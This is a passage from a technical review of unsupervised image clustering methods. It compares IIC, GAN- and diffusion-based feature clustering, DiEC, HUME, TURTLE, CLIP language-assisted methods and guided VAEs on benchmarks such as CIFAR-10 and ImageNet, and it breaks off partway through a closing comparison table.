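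These results show that the person who chooses the alterations in contrastive learning can also move the features from colour to shape by changing the temperature or the comparison images. To avoid the trade-off, Robinson and colleagues developed a method that repeatedly disturbs the features the encoder currently relies on, forcing it to use others as well. They report that the method suppressed fewer properties. But when an encoder records both colour and shape, whether images are grouped by one or the other still depends on a later clustering step.

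### When colour is the category

Recolouring helps on CIFAR-10 because a red car and a blue car are both automobiles, but it would do harm if the goal were to sort tomatoes by ripeness. The two-factor calculation can be applied to this case with ripeness in place of the background and tomato variety in place of the object's shape. If random colour changes make a ripe tomato look unripe, or the reverse, in 30% of pairs, sorting by ripeness scores 0.082 nats and sorting by variety scores 0.595. IIC would therefore favour sorting by variety, which is the wrong partition for this task, because recolouring alters the property that should determine the groups.

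Stained tissue raises a similar problem. Pathologists use dyes to give different structures different colours, and a strong colour change could hide the distinction they need. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) cites earlier work on contrastive learning in which some alterations destroyed the information in a feature and so hindered the encoder from learning it. A milder colour change might preserve the difference between two dyes while hiding variation in lighting, but choosing it requires knowing how large each difference is. Default alterations taken from work on photographs of animals and vehicles aren't based on that knowledge.

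### What the clusters contain

Zhang and Liu's later objective is related to IIC's. It uses the diagonal of the same joint table, which records how often both views are assigned to the same cluster. The network starts with 64 possible clusters, without information about the true number of classes.

In one run on Fashion-MNIST, the network sorted the images into 11 clusters. Two were almost entirely bags, one with visible handles or straps and the other mostly without. Two more contained upper-body clothes divided by texture, with mostly patterned garments in one and mostly plain ones in the other. The most common class made up only 47% of the patterned cluster and 31% of the plain one, so both clusters mixed garments with different labels, such as pullovers and shirts. The alterations (rotation, cropping, mirroring and changes of brightness and contrast) do not remove a pattern from a fabric,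 so texture remained a usable cue. The description of the clusters is based on small samples of images from that single run, and the researchers did not measure texture.

On MNIST, the same approach gave ten clusters, each at least 97% pure. On CIFAR-10, it failed despite a high score. With greyscale images, the objective reached 1.05, not far below the 1.21 it reached on MNIST, yet the NMI between the clusters and the classes was only about 0.07. The network had found properties that both views shared, but they had almost nothing to do with the objects. In some of the failed runs, Zhang and Liu matched IIC's colour changes, crops and Sobel filter, so similar alterations don't guarantee a similar partition. The two methods also differ in their networks, objectives and search for good weights.

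*SiamMM* (Wang, Huang and Liang, 2024), which combines altered views with a mixture model, had much more success on photographs. It pulls the features of two views of an image towards each other and towards the centres of the nearest clusters, but doesn't maximise mutual information. It starts with up to 100,000 clusters and repeatedly merges those whose centres are closest. About 1,000 clusters remained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The final number was also close to the number of classes on two smaller versions of the dataset, with 100 and 200 classes.

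The researchers labelled each of 1,000 clusters with its most common class, which gave 56.3% of the images the right label. The same procedure gave 33.3% for SimCLR and 51.0% for BYOL, another method that learns from pairs of views. This score is closer to purity than to one-to-one accuracy, but with 1,000 classes it still shows that clusters formed without labels can follow semantic categories quite closely.

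However, the method also split some categories into several clusters. Wang and colleagues show this with photographs of eggnog, whiskey jars, spiny lobsters and mosques, and report subtle differences in texture or background between the clusters. They say such differences appear consistently across many classes, and regard this as useful, for example for finding mislabelled images. They chose the examples themselves and did not count how many clusters depended on the background, so its overall influence is unknown.

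## Clustering the hidden features of generative models

Methods such as IIC depend on which image alterations a researcher chooses. Another way to cluster images without labels is to train a generative model as usual, pass each image through it, and run k-means on the values in one of its hidden layers. Because this method doesn't use a cluster code, it can help explain why codes such as ClusterGAN's followed the background. Either the model never learned features that distinguish objects, or it learned them but the code recorded something else.

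In the two-factor example, suppose a hidden layer has two units with very little noise. The first is −3 for dark backgrounds and 3 for light ones, and the second is −1 for squares and 1 for crosses. A linear classifier trained with shape labels would use the second unit to classify every image correctly. K-means with two clusters would split the images by background, because that removes 9 units of squared error and splitting by shape removes only 1. The layer represents shape, but shape has less weight than background. If the layer had no unit for shape, the classifier would fail too.

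### Clusters from a GAN's discriminator

GANs were the first generative models in which researchers tried this on photographs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs*, wanted to prevent mode collapse. GANs that receive class labels suffer less from it, because the generator has to produce every class. Liu and colleagues replaced the labels with clusters:

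1. The discriminator, still untrained, turns a sample of real images into features, and k-means divides these into 100 clusters.
2. The GAN trains with cluster numbers in place of class labels. The generator has to produce images that resemble the real members of a given cluster.
3. After a fixed number of updates (25,000 on CIFAR-10), k-means clusters the images again, using the discriminator's improved features.
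4. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each new cluster with an old one, keeping as many images as possible under the same number, so that the generator's task does not change abruptly.

On CIFAR-10 the clusters had an NMI of 0.33 with the classes. Even 100 equal-sized clusters that each contained a single class would score only 0.67, because splitting a class across several clusters lowers NMI. But the purity in the same table is too low for any partition with an NMI of 0.33, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

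On ImageNet, NMI was 0.17, compared with 0.007 for random clusters and a maximum of 0.80 for 100 equal clusters made up of whole classes. Liu and colleagues observed that many clusters showed broader categories, such as people or animals, that do not match a single ImageNet class.

The clusters reduced the generator's FID (lower is better) from 28.1 to 18.0 on CIFAR-10. Random cluster numbers gave 29.0, so the improvement depended on what the images in each cluster had in common. A GAN with the true class labels reached only 23.6. The clusters outnumbered the classes, which helped, since FID rose to 32.6 with only ten clusters. Still, a partition can evidently help a generator a great deal without matching the classes closely.

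### Clusters in a generator's layers

Georgopoulos, Chrysos and colleagues (2021), in *Cluster-guided Image Synthesis with Unconditional Models*, clustered the generator's hidden features instead. They passed random inputs through the first few layers of GANs that others had trained and applied k-means to the resulting values. For each cluster, they trained a small network to produce new inputs whose features fell in that cluster.

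In a GAN trained on celebrity photographs, two clusters in the first layer separated men from women. Later layers grouped images by geometry and colour, and some of their clusters mixed hair tone with background. In another GAN trained on faces, the clusters included people with hats, bald people and faces turned to one side. One generator can therefore contain several partitions at different depths, as the multi-facet VAE was designed to. Someone still has to choose the layer and the number of clusters, and interpret each cluster.

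For comparison, Georgopoulos and colleagues trained ClusterGAN and the self-conditioned GAN on faces, with four clusters each. One of the self-conditioned GAN's clusters contained faces with dark backgrounds, and the other three had no clear theme. In ClusterGAN's clusters, the share of faces that a commercial classifier labelled female ranged only from 73% to 89%. The share was 100% in a cluster from a generator layer that the researchers had selected for this attribute.

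This supports the idea that a GAN can represent a distinction that a built-in code misses. But the comparison used different GANs, so it doesn't show that ClusterGAN's own layers contained the distinction. Also, the method clusters generated images, and faces vary much less in content than the photographs in CIFAR-10.

### A denoiser trained on ImageNet

Diffusion models provide better evidence because their networks can process real photographs directly. In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) trained a U-Net to remove noise from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They used no labels, altered views or clustering objective.

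The U-Net reduces the resolution in stages and then restores it. Between these two halves is a middle block with 512 channels, each a grid of values that shows where in the image a certain feature occurs. Kadkhodaie and colleagues averaged each channel over all positions, which gave 512 numbers per image, and then averaged these over several random draws of noise. Averaging over positions removes most of the information about where small details are. The averages can still reflect where large structures are, because each value in the block depends on an area larger than the whole image and the network responds differently near the borders.

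To decide which block to use, the researchers measured how many channels were active at once. For d channels with averages a₁ to a_d, the participation ratio is

PR = (Σᵢ aᵢ)² / (d · Σᵢ aᵢ²)

If m of the d channels are equally active and the rest are silent, PR is m/d. The ratio rose within the encoder blocks and fell in the middle block, which suggests that the network begins to suppress noise there. For a typical image, roughly 100 to 150 of the 512 channels carried most of the activity. The direction of the middle block's averages also changed least when the noise level changed.

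Some channels responded to only a few images. One responded most strongly to dog faces, another to birds on branches, and others to regular lattices or cylindrical objects. Other channels were active for almost every image. Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggest that these encode common properties such as brightness and the overall layout of a scene. So this network did learn features specific to certain objects, although it was trained only to remove noise.

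They also tested what the averages contain by generating new images with the same 512 averages as a given photograph. The new images shared the photograph's large-scale layout and many of its details, but the details could appear in different places. When the researchers searched for the photographs with the most similar averages, a butterfly matched other butterflies, and a tray of food matched collections of similar objects. The closest images by pixel distance were much less alike in content.

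The researchers then applied k-means to the averages of about 50,000 photographs not used in training. One cluster contained various circular objects, another contained athletes or dogs on grass, and a third contained different sea creatures on a blue background. The clusters grouped dogs by pose rather than breed, and cars by the direction they faced rather than their make. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call the shared property "the gist of the scene", a term from research on human vision, and conclude that the clusters only partly match object identity.

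The sea creatures resemble ClusterGAN's blue images, but the images in these clusters share layout, texture and often a general kind of object as well as colour. The evidence is again mostly visual, since the researchers report no accuracy or NMI against the ImageNet classes and no measurement of colour.

They do measure how well the clusters are separated. In 100 randomly chosen pairs, the cluster centres were always more than two standard deviations apart, whereas the ImageNet classes overlapped much more. This separation is only limited evidence for natural groups, because k-means also divides data without gaps. For example, if one cuts a single bell curve at its mean, the centres of the two halves are 2.6 of their own standard deviations apart. The comparison with the ImageNet classes does show that distance in this layer favours other groups.

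*Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result that helps to explain how groups can form without a clustering objective. If the data come from a mixture of Gaussians that each vary in only a few directions, training a suitably restricted denoiser can be equivalent to finding these sets of directions. The result assumes that the data already contain groups, and it doesn't imply that the groups in real photographs are object classes.

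### DiEC's search for a layer and a noise level

Kadkhodaie and colleagues chose the middle block for its response to noise. *DiEC* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead searches the layers and noise levels of a trained diffusion model for the features that form the clearest clusters. The noise level matters because the same layer can produce different features when the image is noisier.

For each combination, k-means divides the features into K clusters, with K set to the known number of classes. The method then computes the Scott Score:

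SS = N · (ln det T − ln det W)

N is the number of images. The matrix T describes how the features scatter around their overall mean, and W describes how they scatter around the mean of their own cluster. A determinant measures the volume that the scatter fills, so the score, which is calculated without labels, is high when the clusters are compact compared with the whole dataset.

The search has two stages:

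1. For every layer, DiEC reduces the features to the same number of dimensions, calculates the score at many noise levels, and smooths it across neighbouring levels. It selects the layer with the highest average over its best levels, for example the top 20%.
2. Within that layer, it returns to the original features and selects the noise level with the highest smoothed score.

DiEC then fine-tunes the network. A small added network adjusts the features, and a self-training loss sharpens uncertain cluster assignments. If an image has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two equally large clusters, squaring and rescaling them gives a new target of 0.94 and 0.06. Training moves the assignments towards such targets, which the method recalculates at intervals. Another loss term encourages neighbouring images to have similar assignments. The usual denoising loss, applied at random noise levels, preserves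 the model's ability to generate images.

Self-training strengthens whatever partition k-means found at the start. If that partition follows colour, sharper assignments would not regroup the images by object. The neighbour term might favour backgrounds, because the published formula calculates closeness from the images themselves, and photographs with the same background are often close in pixel distance. It is unclear whether Hu and colleagues applied the formula literally to pixels.

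On the handwritten digits of USPS, they measured the contribution of each stage:

| Version of DiEC | Accuracy on USPS |
|---|---|
| Random layer and noise level | 40.6% |
| Selected layer, random noise level | 45.2% |
| Selected layer and noise level | 96.8% |
| With all fine-tuning | 98.5% |

Almost all of the improvement came from selecting the features, and most of that came from choosing the noise level. The trained model already contained a nearly perfect partition of the digits, but randomly chosen features would usually have missed it.

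On CIFAR-10, the complete DiEC method reached an accuracy of 71.4%, an NMI of 0.62 and an adjusted Rand index of 0.56. In the same comparison, ClusterGAN's accuracy was 26.2% and IIC's was 61.7%. Contrastive Clustering, which compares altered views, was more accurate, at 79.0%, although Hu and colleagues write that DiEC outperforms it.

This is strong evidence that a diffusion model's features can produce clusters of objects without altered views. A partition based only on background colour would be very unlikely to place 71% of the images correctly. But the breakdown by stage covers only USPS, so we don't know how accurate the CIFAR-10 clusters were before fine-tuning.

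### When the clearest clusters are colours

Nothing in the Scott Score distinguishes an object from a colour. Suppose that in the two-factor example, one layer has a single unit that records the background as −4 or 4, and another has a single unit that records the shape as −3 or 3. In both layers, random noise adds a variance of 1. The variance around the overall mean is 17 in the first layer and 10 in the second, while the variance within a cluster is about 1 in both. Per image, the scores are

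background: ln 17 = 2.83, and shape: ln 10 = 2.30

The search would therefore choose the layer that records the background. If shape were the class label, the resulting clusters would be no more accurate than chance, despite the higher score.

The score has an advantage over squared error because, for a fixed partition, multiplying a unit by ten changes T and W equally and leaves the score the same. A split by background therefore scores higher only if its two groups are more distinct relative to the variation within them, not merely because its unit has larger values. However, the partition comes from k-means, which gives more weight to units with larger values.

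Hu and colleagues show that the score closely follows label accuracy across layers on USPS and across noise levels on MNIST. Both datasets contain greyscale digits on plain backgrounds, so the images cannot be grouped by background colour instead. A harder test would use digits on coloured backgrounds and check whether the features with the highest score group the images by digit or by colour.

In the ImageNet study, clusters based on the gist of a scene were better separated than the classes, so a score that rewards separation would probably be higher for those clusters. DiEC's CIFAR-10 result shows that this problem does not always prevent good clustering, but a high score alone does not guarantee that each cluster contains objects of the same class.

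### ClusterDDPM and CLUDI

Two other methods combine clustering with diffusion, but neither clusters the hidden features of a trained image denoiser. *ClusterDDPM* (2023) adds a separate encoder that turns each image into a latent. Xu and colleagues describe its training as alternating between two steps. The first fits a mixture of Gaussians to the latents. The second trains the encoder and a diffusion model together, so that the model can generate images from the latents and the latents match the mixture more closely.

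The encoder learns its features from the images being clustered rather than taking them from another pretrained model. The design resembles VaDE with a diffusion model as the decoder. *ClusterDDPM* proves that, under certain constraints, the second step raises a lower bound on the quantity that ordinary expectation-maximisation (the standard way to fit a mixture) maximises. The proof justifies the training procedure but does not determine whether the mixture groups images by object or by colour.

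ClusterDDPM scored 30.5% on CIFAR-10 in Hu and colleagues' comparison, less than half of DiEC's accuracy. Both methods use diffusion, so that alone doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a powerful diffusion model can infer much of an image's content while removing noise, so ClusterDDPM's separate latent doesn't need to encode the object. DiEC takes its features from the denoising network itself. But the methods also differ in their fine-tuning, and nobody has isolated the effect of where the features come from.

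*Clustering via Self-Supervised Diffusion* (Uziel, Chelly and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUDI, which uses diffusion only to assign clusters and takes its image features from DINO, a separate pretrained network. DINO learned from ImageNet without labels by matching its outputs for different versions of the same image, and CLUDI keeps it fixed. Starting from random numbers, CLUDI repeatedly removes noise, guided at each step by DINO's features, until it has a short vector, which a final layer converts into cluster probabilities. It repeats this from several random starting points and averages the probabilities.

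During training, one branch of the model produces assignments in this way, and another learns to predict them from features damaged by setting a random 20% of the values to zero and adding noise. The loss also assumes that the clusters are equally common.

CLUDI grouped 95.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but most of this accuracy came from DINO's features. A simpler classifier that Uziel and colleagues trained without labels on the same fixed features reached 89.0% with the larger version of DINO and 91.2% with the smaller one. Diffusion added about six points to the first result and three to the second. CLUDI never generates an image, so its accuracy doesn't show what a network learns from generating images.

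### Object features without priority

The channels for dog faces and birds on branches are evidence that generative training teaches some high-level features. DiEC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is further evidence, though its fine-tuning may have improved the features. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also cite earlier work in which classifiers and other systems used a diffusion model's hidden values with considerable success. Such systems usually rely on labels to learn which features to use.

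K-means receives no such guidance. In one experiment in the ImageNet study, the researchers started k-means from the average features of each labelled class. The classes were not a stable solution, and k-means moved images between clusters until it again grouped them by the gist of the scene. No step of k-means can increase the squared error, so in this layer the final clusters fit the features better than the classes did.

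The size of the channel values may partly explain this. The channels that respond to almost every image have larger values on average than the specialised ones. A difference in brightness or layout can therefore add more to the distance between two images than the presence of a dog's face, much as the background unit outweighed the shape unit in the two-factor example. Rescaling the channels would change how much each contributes to the distance, but the denoising objective gives no reason to choose a scale that favours objects.

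How well clusters match the labels also depends on how finely the classes are divided. A cluster of different dog breeds in the same pose would be wrong under ImageNet's labels, which separate many breeds, but correct under CIFAR-10's, which put all dogs in one class. This could help to explain why DiEC recovered the CIFAR-10 classes fairly well while the ImageNet clusters matched object identity only partly. A cluster that mixes dogs with athletes on grass would be wrong under either set of labels.

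ClusterGAN's failure may still have a different cause. The model learned from 50,000 images rather than 1.2 million, and Ye and colleagues gained very little by applying a different clustering method to its features. If those features were the encoder's output, they came from a network trained only to recover the code and the noise. The discriminator's hidden layers may contain more information, as they did in the GAN of Ntelemis and colleagues. Training a linear classifier with labels on each hidden layer of ClusterGAN would show whether the model had learned to distinguish the objects.

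## Adding outside information: pretrained encoders, text and guiding variables

A linear classifier trained with labels can learn to use the parts of a hidden layer that record objects and ignore the parts that record backgrounds. *The Pursuit of Human Labeling* (Gadetsky and Brbić, 2023) reverses this procedure with HUME, a method that starts without labels and searches for a set of labels that a linear classifier can easily predict. Some of HUME's features come from an encoder pretrained on a much larger collection of images, so it uses information that the dataset being labelled doesn't contain.

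### Searching for labels that are easy to predict

HUME assumes that the classes people assign are linearly separable in any sufficiently good set of features, meaning that weighted sums of the features are enough to tell the classes apart. One network may also find some accidental grouping easy, but a second network, trained differently, is less likely to find the same accident easy. HUME therefore looks for a partition that is easy in two sets of features at once. One set comes from MoCo v2, a contrastive encoder trained on the dataset to be clustered, and the other from a large outside encoder. The search repeats four steps:

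1. A linear layer on the MoCo features assigns images to K clusters, at random to begin with.
2. HUME draws two separate batches of images. It trains a linear classifier on the outside encoder's features to predict the clusters of the first batch.
3. It measures how well this classifier predicts the clusters of the second batch.
4. It adjusts the layer from step 1 to make the prediction easier.

The clusters are separable in the MoCo features by construction, because a linear layer produces them. The quantity to minimise is

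E[cross-entropy between cluster and prediction] − η · H(c)

with η = 10. Without the entropy term, HUME could put every image in one cluster, which any classifier predicts perfectly.

In the two-factor example, this objective would rule out grouping by parity, which isn't linearly separable. Background and shape are each linearly separable, so it would allow grouping by either one if both encoders recorded both factors. If the outside encoder had discarded the background, it would allow only shape. The assumption therefore rules out most arbitrary partitions, but any preference for objects over backgrounds has to come from the encoders.

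On CIFAR-10, HUME reached 88.4% accuracy with DINOv2, a successor to the DINO encoder that CLUDI uses, by taking a majority vote over 100 runs. A linear classifier trained with labels on the MoCo features reached 89.5%. K-means on the MoCo and DINOv2 features together reached 81.4%, so the search added seven points. Across the partitions HUME produced, the objective correlated at 0.93 with the distance from the true classes, so a low value was a good sign that a partition was close to them.

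The gap between HUME and the supervised classifier was much larger on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, where HUME reached 55.5% and the classifier 72.5%. Gadetsky and Brbić also assume that the number of classes and their relative sizes are known in advance.

### TURTLE and the widest margin

TURTLE, the method introduced in *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić, 2024), drops the encoder trained on the target dataset and uses only pretrained encoders, which it keeps fixed. A linear layer on each encoder's features outputs cluster probabilities, and TURTLE averages these to get the partition. It then trains a linear classifier in each feature space to predict this partition, adds up the classifiers' losses, and adjusts the layers that output the cluster probabilities to lower the total. An entropy term again discourages unequal clusters.

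The researchers' analysis for two clusters explains which partitions this procedure favours. The margin of a partition is the distance from the boundary between the clusters to the nearest image. If w holds the weights of the classifier with the widest possible margin, the margin is 1/‖w‖, and the loss is at least

g · ‖w‖²

where g is a positive factor. A low loss therefore requires a wide margin. Gadetsky and colleagues call the derivation "rather informal", because it relies on how the classifier behaves after very many training steps, whereas TURTLE uses ten.

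Adding losses across encoders can give a different result from k-means. Suppose that one encoder records the background as −3 or 3 and the shape as −1 or 1, and another records the background as −0.2 or 0.2 and the shape as −2 or 2. K-means on the joined features would split by background, because that removes 9.04 units of squared error and splitting by shape removes only 5. With ‖w‖² as a stand-in for the loss, the total loss is 1/9 + 25, or 25.1, for background and 1 + 1/4, or 1.25, for shape. TURTLE would favour shape, because the background is hard to separate in the second encoder. If both encoders recorded the background more strongly than the shape, TURTLE would favour the background.

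The table compares three methods that used the same two pretrained encoders. HUME's figure is the better of two versions.

| Dataset | Classes | K-means | HUME | TURTLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 68.9% | 75.3% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.1% | 83.9% | 89.1% |
| Food-101 | 101 | 78.0% | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| Birdsnap, bird species | 500 | 54.0% | 57.3% | 67.8% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 64.8% | 68.1% | 72.4% |

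In the GEMINI experiments on CIFAR-10, k-means did about as well as the new objective once both had good features. Here all three methods have equally good features, and TURTLE still beats k-means by 8 to 29 points.

On CIFAR-10, TURTLE reached 98.5% to 99.0% accuracy when it combined DINOv2's features with those of different CLIP encoders. With only the features of CLIP's convolutional encoders, it reached 57% to 77%, so DINOv2 contributed a great deal. A linear classifier trained with labels on DINOv2's features reached 99.5%.

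### Comparison with CLIP's own classifications

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million images with accompanying text so that each image and its text would have similar features. CLIP can therefore do zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled images. A user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a frog" for each class, and CLIP assigns the image to the class whose phrase has features most similar to the image's.

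Gadetsky and colleagues compared the two approaches on 26 datasets, including satellite images, traffic signs, textures and medical images. Using only features from the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, TURTLE had about the same average accuracy as zero-shot classification with that version, and did better on 13 datasets. With DINOv2 features added, it did better on 15 and averaged four points higher. Its largest lead was 35 points, on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing types of land use. With features from only the largest version of CLIP, however, TURTLE averaged 60.1%, compared with 63.7% for zero-shot classification.

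The two tasks differ, however. CLIP receives the class names and classifies each image without training on the dataset. TURTLE receives only the number of classes but trains on the whole unlabelled dataset, and its clusters have no names. The scoring procedure then uses the true labels to find the best match between clusters and classes. Someone without labels would have to look at the clusters and name them.

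Unlike the ClusterGAN researchers, Gadetsky and colleagues chose their settings without labels. They produced 50 partitions per dataset by varying the learning rate and other options, then kept the one that linear classifiers predicted best in cross-validation. On 20 of the 26 datasets, the chosen partition was the best of the 50 or within about 1.5 points of it.

### Whether this counts as unsupervised

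Gadetsky and colleagues call TURTLE fully unsupervised. In support of this, nobody labels an image in the dataset, names a class or chooses a run by its accuracy. Captions and class labels don't seem essential for training the outside encoder either. HUME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.4% with DINOv2, which learned without either, compared with 88.2% with CLIP, which learned from captions, and 85.9% with BiT, which learned from labelled images. The three encoders also differ in size and training data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of captions or labels, but they show that an encoder can work without either.

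Human choices shaped these pretrained encoders, starting with their training data. CLIP learned partly from captions, which people write about what they consider important in a picture, so a caption is much more likely to mention a bird than the average brightness of the sky. DINOv2 didn't use captions, but its developers assembled its 142 million training images largely by searching for web images similar to those in existing curated datasets. They also chose which image alterations its features should ignore.

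Labels influence the choice of encoder too. As Gadetsky and Brbić note, researchers often judge self-supervised encoders by using labels to train a linear classifier on their features. An encoder that separated photographs by brightness but not by object would do badly on this test, and few people would use it for clustering. Across the 26 datasets, TURTLE's accuracy with CLIP correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of a supervised linear classifier on the same features.

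The number of classes is also information supplied by humans, and it can determine which grouping emerges. Gadetsky and colleagues ran TURTLE on four subsets of ImageNet that have both broad and narrow labels. On one subset of animals, TURTLE matched the broad classes with 96.0% accuracy when asked for 17 groups, and the narrow classes with 87.0% accuracy when asked for 68. On another subset, it recovered the narrow classes better, with 85.5% accuracy for 260 groups compared with 73.1% for 13. The researchers suggest that the broad classes in such subsets were too varied.

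Courrier and Biernacki (2026), in *From Unsupervised to Guided Clustering*, go further and argue that clustering is never purely unsupervised, because analysts steer it through their choice of features, distances and settings. By that definition no clustering method is unsupervised, so the term is useless for comparing them. It seems more helpful to say that TURTLE is unsupervised with respect to the target dataset but relies on human choices made elsewhere. Its near-perfect score on CIFAR-10 is therefore not evidence that the dataset's pixels alone single out the ten classes.

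Methods that learned only from CIFAR-10 images and chosen alterations of them were not far behind HUME. In the 2023 comparison, SCAN reached 83.3% and SPICE, another method that learns features before clustering, reached 84.5%. HUME's outside encoder and its search together account for its lead of about four points over SPICE.

### Letting nouns reshape the features

CLIP's text encoder provides another source of outside information. Language-assisted clustering uses it without being told the class names, by choosing suitable words from a large dictionary. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Provable Importance of Gradients for Language-assisted Image Clustering*, describe a method called GradNorm that works as follows:

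1. K-means divides CLIP's image features into many small clusters. The rule of one cluster per 600 images gives about 83 for the CIFAR-10 training set.
2. A single-layer classifier learns to predict these clusters from the image features.
3. CLIP's text encoder turns nouns from WordNet into features, each noun in a phrase such as "a photo of" something. The classifier then assigns each noun to a cluster, as if it were an image.
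4. For each cluster, GradNorm keeps the five nouns that fit it best.
5. Each image receives a text counterpart, which is a weighted average of the chosen nouns' features.
6. K-means divides the joined image and text features into the final clusters.

To decide how well a noun fits, the method computes how strongly the noun would change the classifier's weights in a training step. If πⱼ is the probability that the classifier gives to cluster j for this noun, the score is proportional to

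Σⱼ πⱼ² + 1 − 2 · max πⱼ

Lower scores are better. A noun with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for two clusters scores 0.005, while an undecided noun with 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.5. Peng and colleagues prove an upper limit on the share of relevant nouns that this filter rejects. The limit is small when there are many images and nouns and the classifier's error can be made small.

The weights in step 5 depend on how similar the noun's features rⱼ are to the image's features e:

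weight of noun j = exp(e · rⱼ / κ) / Σₘ exp(e · rₘ / κ), with κ = 0.006

Meng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Deep Modality-Shared Self-Expressiveness for Image Clustering with Textual Information*, choose and combine the words differently. Their method, DeepMORSE, selects the nouns closest to each cluster's centre and then approximates each image's features with a weighted sum of at most five of them. It also trains two small networks to adjust the image and text features. Training pushes each image's features to resemble a combination of other images' features, and requires the same combination to work for the text counterparts:

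minimise ‖xⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢⱼ xᵢ‖² + ‖tⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢⱼ tᵢ‖²

Here xⱼ and tⱼ are the image and text features of image j. Both kinds of feature share the weights cᵢⱼ, and each image is excluded from its own sum. An additional term keeps the features from collapsing. Airplanes in the same sky might help to approximate a bird's image features, but they would be less useful for approximating its text features, which are made from words for birds. The shared weights should therefore favour other birds.

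The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the two papers. Every method except SeCu uses the same medium-sized version of CLIP.

| Method | Text used | CIFAR-10, ACC |
|---|---|---|
| K-means on CLIP's image features | none | 74.2% |
| PRO-DSC, an image-only relative of DeepMORSE | none | 86.7% |
| CLIP zero-shot | the ten class names | 90.0% |
| GradNorm | selected nouns | 91.1% |
| DeepMORSE | selected nouns | 92.3% |
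| MCA, an earlier language-assisted method | selected nouns | 92.7% |
| SeCu, without CLIP | none | 88.5% or 93.0% |

With a larger version of CLIP, GradNorm reached 95.3%. The two papers give different figures for SeCu and do not explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, a method without text matched the language-assisted methods on this dataset. The benefit of text is clearer on photographs of 15 dog breeds, where PRO-DSC reached 32.3% and DeepMORSE reached 87.9%.

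The method computes the text counterpart from the image's own features and a fixed list of words, so by the data-processing inequality the counterpart cannot contain more information about the image's class than those features do. But it does change the distances between images. Two photographs that CLIP associates with the same noun move closer together, even if their backgrounds differ, and k-means then finds a different partition.

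The dictionary also favours the usual labels, because WordNet's nouns are mostly names for kinds of things and CIFAR-10's search terms came from the same database. But WordNet also includes nouns such as "sky" and "grass". If one of the first small clusters contains photographs of different objects against a blue sky, the filter may well select "sky" for it.

### Choosing the criterion by choosing the words

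With the same formula, a user can specify the criterion by supplying a short list of words for colours or for objects, instead of letting a filter select nouns. In the two-factor example, suppose an image with a dark background has a similarity of 0.25 to the phrase for "dark" and 0.22 to the phrase for "light". With κ = 0.006, the first phrase gets 99.3% of the weight, so the text counterpart is almost purely "dark".

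Suppose also that, in CLIP's image features, splitting by shape removes 0.10 units of squared error and splitting by background removes 0.05. If the two phrases' features have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, the text part adds about 0.10 to the split that the words describe:

| Words supplied | Error removed by background split | Error removed by shape split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| "dark", "light" | 0.15 | 0.10 |
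| "square", "cross" | 0.05 | 0.20 |

K-means would therefore group the same images by background or by shape, as the user requested. If the image features reflected shape more strongly, the colour words might not be enough, and the user would have to give the text part more weight or cluster it alone. This version is still a proposal, because GradNorm and DeepMORSE select their words automatically. Their published scores also compare the clusters with object, texture or action classes, not with a criterion named by a user.

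### A guide for the generative model

Courrier and Biernacki's guided-clustering VAE brings outside information into a generative model through a second variable, the guide y. The model draws a cluster c and a continuous latent z as VaDE does. The decoder then maps z to the mean of a Gaussian, from which the model draws y instead of the input image x.

The encoder still receives only x. Training maximises

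E[log p(y | z)] − β · KL(q(z, c | x) ‖ p(z, c))

Recording the background of x reduces the pixel error in VaDE, but in the guided model it increases the penalty and doesn't help reconstruct y unless the background is related to the guide. If the guide in the two-factor example were a picture that depended only on the object's shape, background would lose its advantage completely. A guide that depended only on the background would have the opposite effect.

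Courrier and Biernacki tested the model on greyscale SVHN house numbers, using MNIST handwritten digits of the same class as guides. With ten clusters, the model's accuracy averaged 62.1% over ten runs. The same model without a guide, which reconstructed the house number itself, averaged 11.6%.

| Model | Guide | SVHN, ACC |
|---|---|---|
| Same VAE, reconstructing its input | no | 11.6% |
| VaDE | no | 30.8% |
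| Multi-facet VAE | no | 56.3% |
| IMSAT | no | 57.3% |
| Guided-clustering VAE | yes | 62.1% |
| ACOL-GAR, which relies on image transformations | no | 76.8% |

The most informative comparison is between the guided and unguided versions of the same VAE. The multi-facet VAE's score comes from a model with many more than ten clusters, so it isn't directly comparable. ACOL-GAR used no guide but did better than the guided model, by exploiting transformations that leave a digit's class unchanged. Courrier and Biernacki object that knowledge of such transformations is often unavailable for other kinds of data, such as sensor measurements.

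The guide also contains almost all of the label information. Someone must know the digit in a house number to pair it with an MNIST image of the same class, and the digit is easy to recognise in the MNIST image, so the model receives something close to a label for every house number during training. Courrier and Biernacki compare the model only with clustering methods, but a classifier trained on the labels used for pairing would be the fairer comparison.

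The second experiment has a more natural guide, the number of breathing interruptions per hour of sleep. The task was to divide 50,000 people into three clusters using seven measurements from each person, including age, body mass index and sleep duration. An unguided model that received the number of interruptions as an additional input separated out the people with many interruptions, but divided the rest by sleep duration, the next largest source of variation. The guided model produced groups with low, intermediate and high numbers of interruptions, although the groups overlapped. Once trained, it needed only the seven measurements to assign someone to a group.

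The researchers present this as a demonstration of the method rather than a medical finding. They say that changing the guide would reorient the clusters. This follows from the objective, but their experiments compare a guided model with an unguided one and don't apply two different guides to the same data.

### When the wanted grouping is missing or weak

The methods need different things from the user besides the images:

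| Method | What the user must supply |
|---|---|
| HUME | number and relative sizes of the classes, two encoders |
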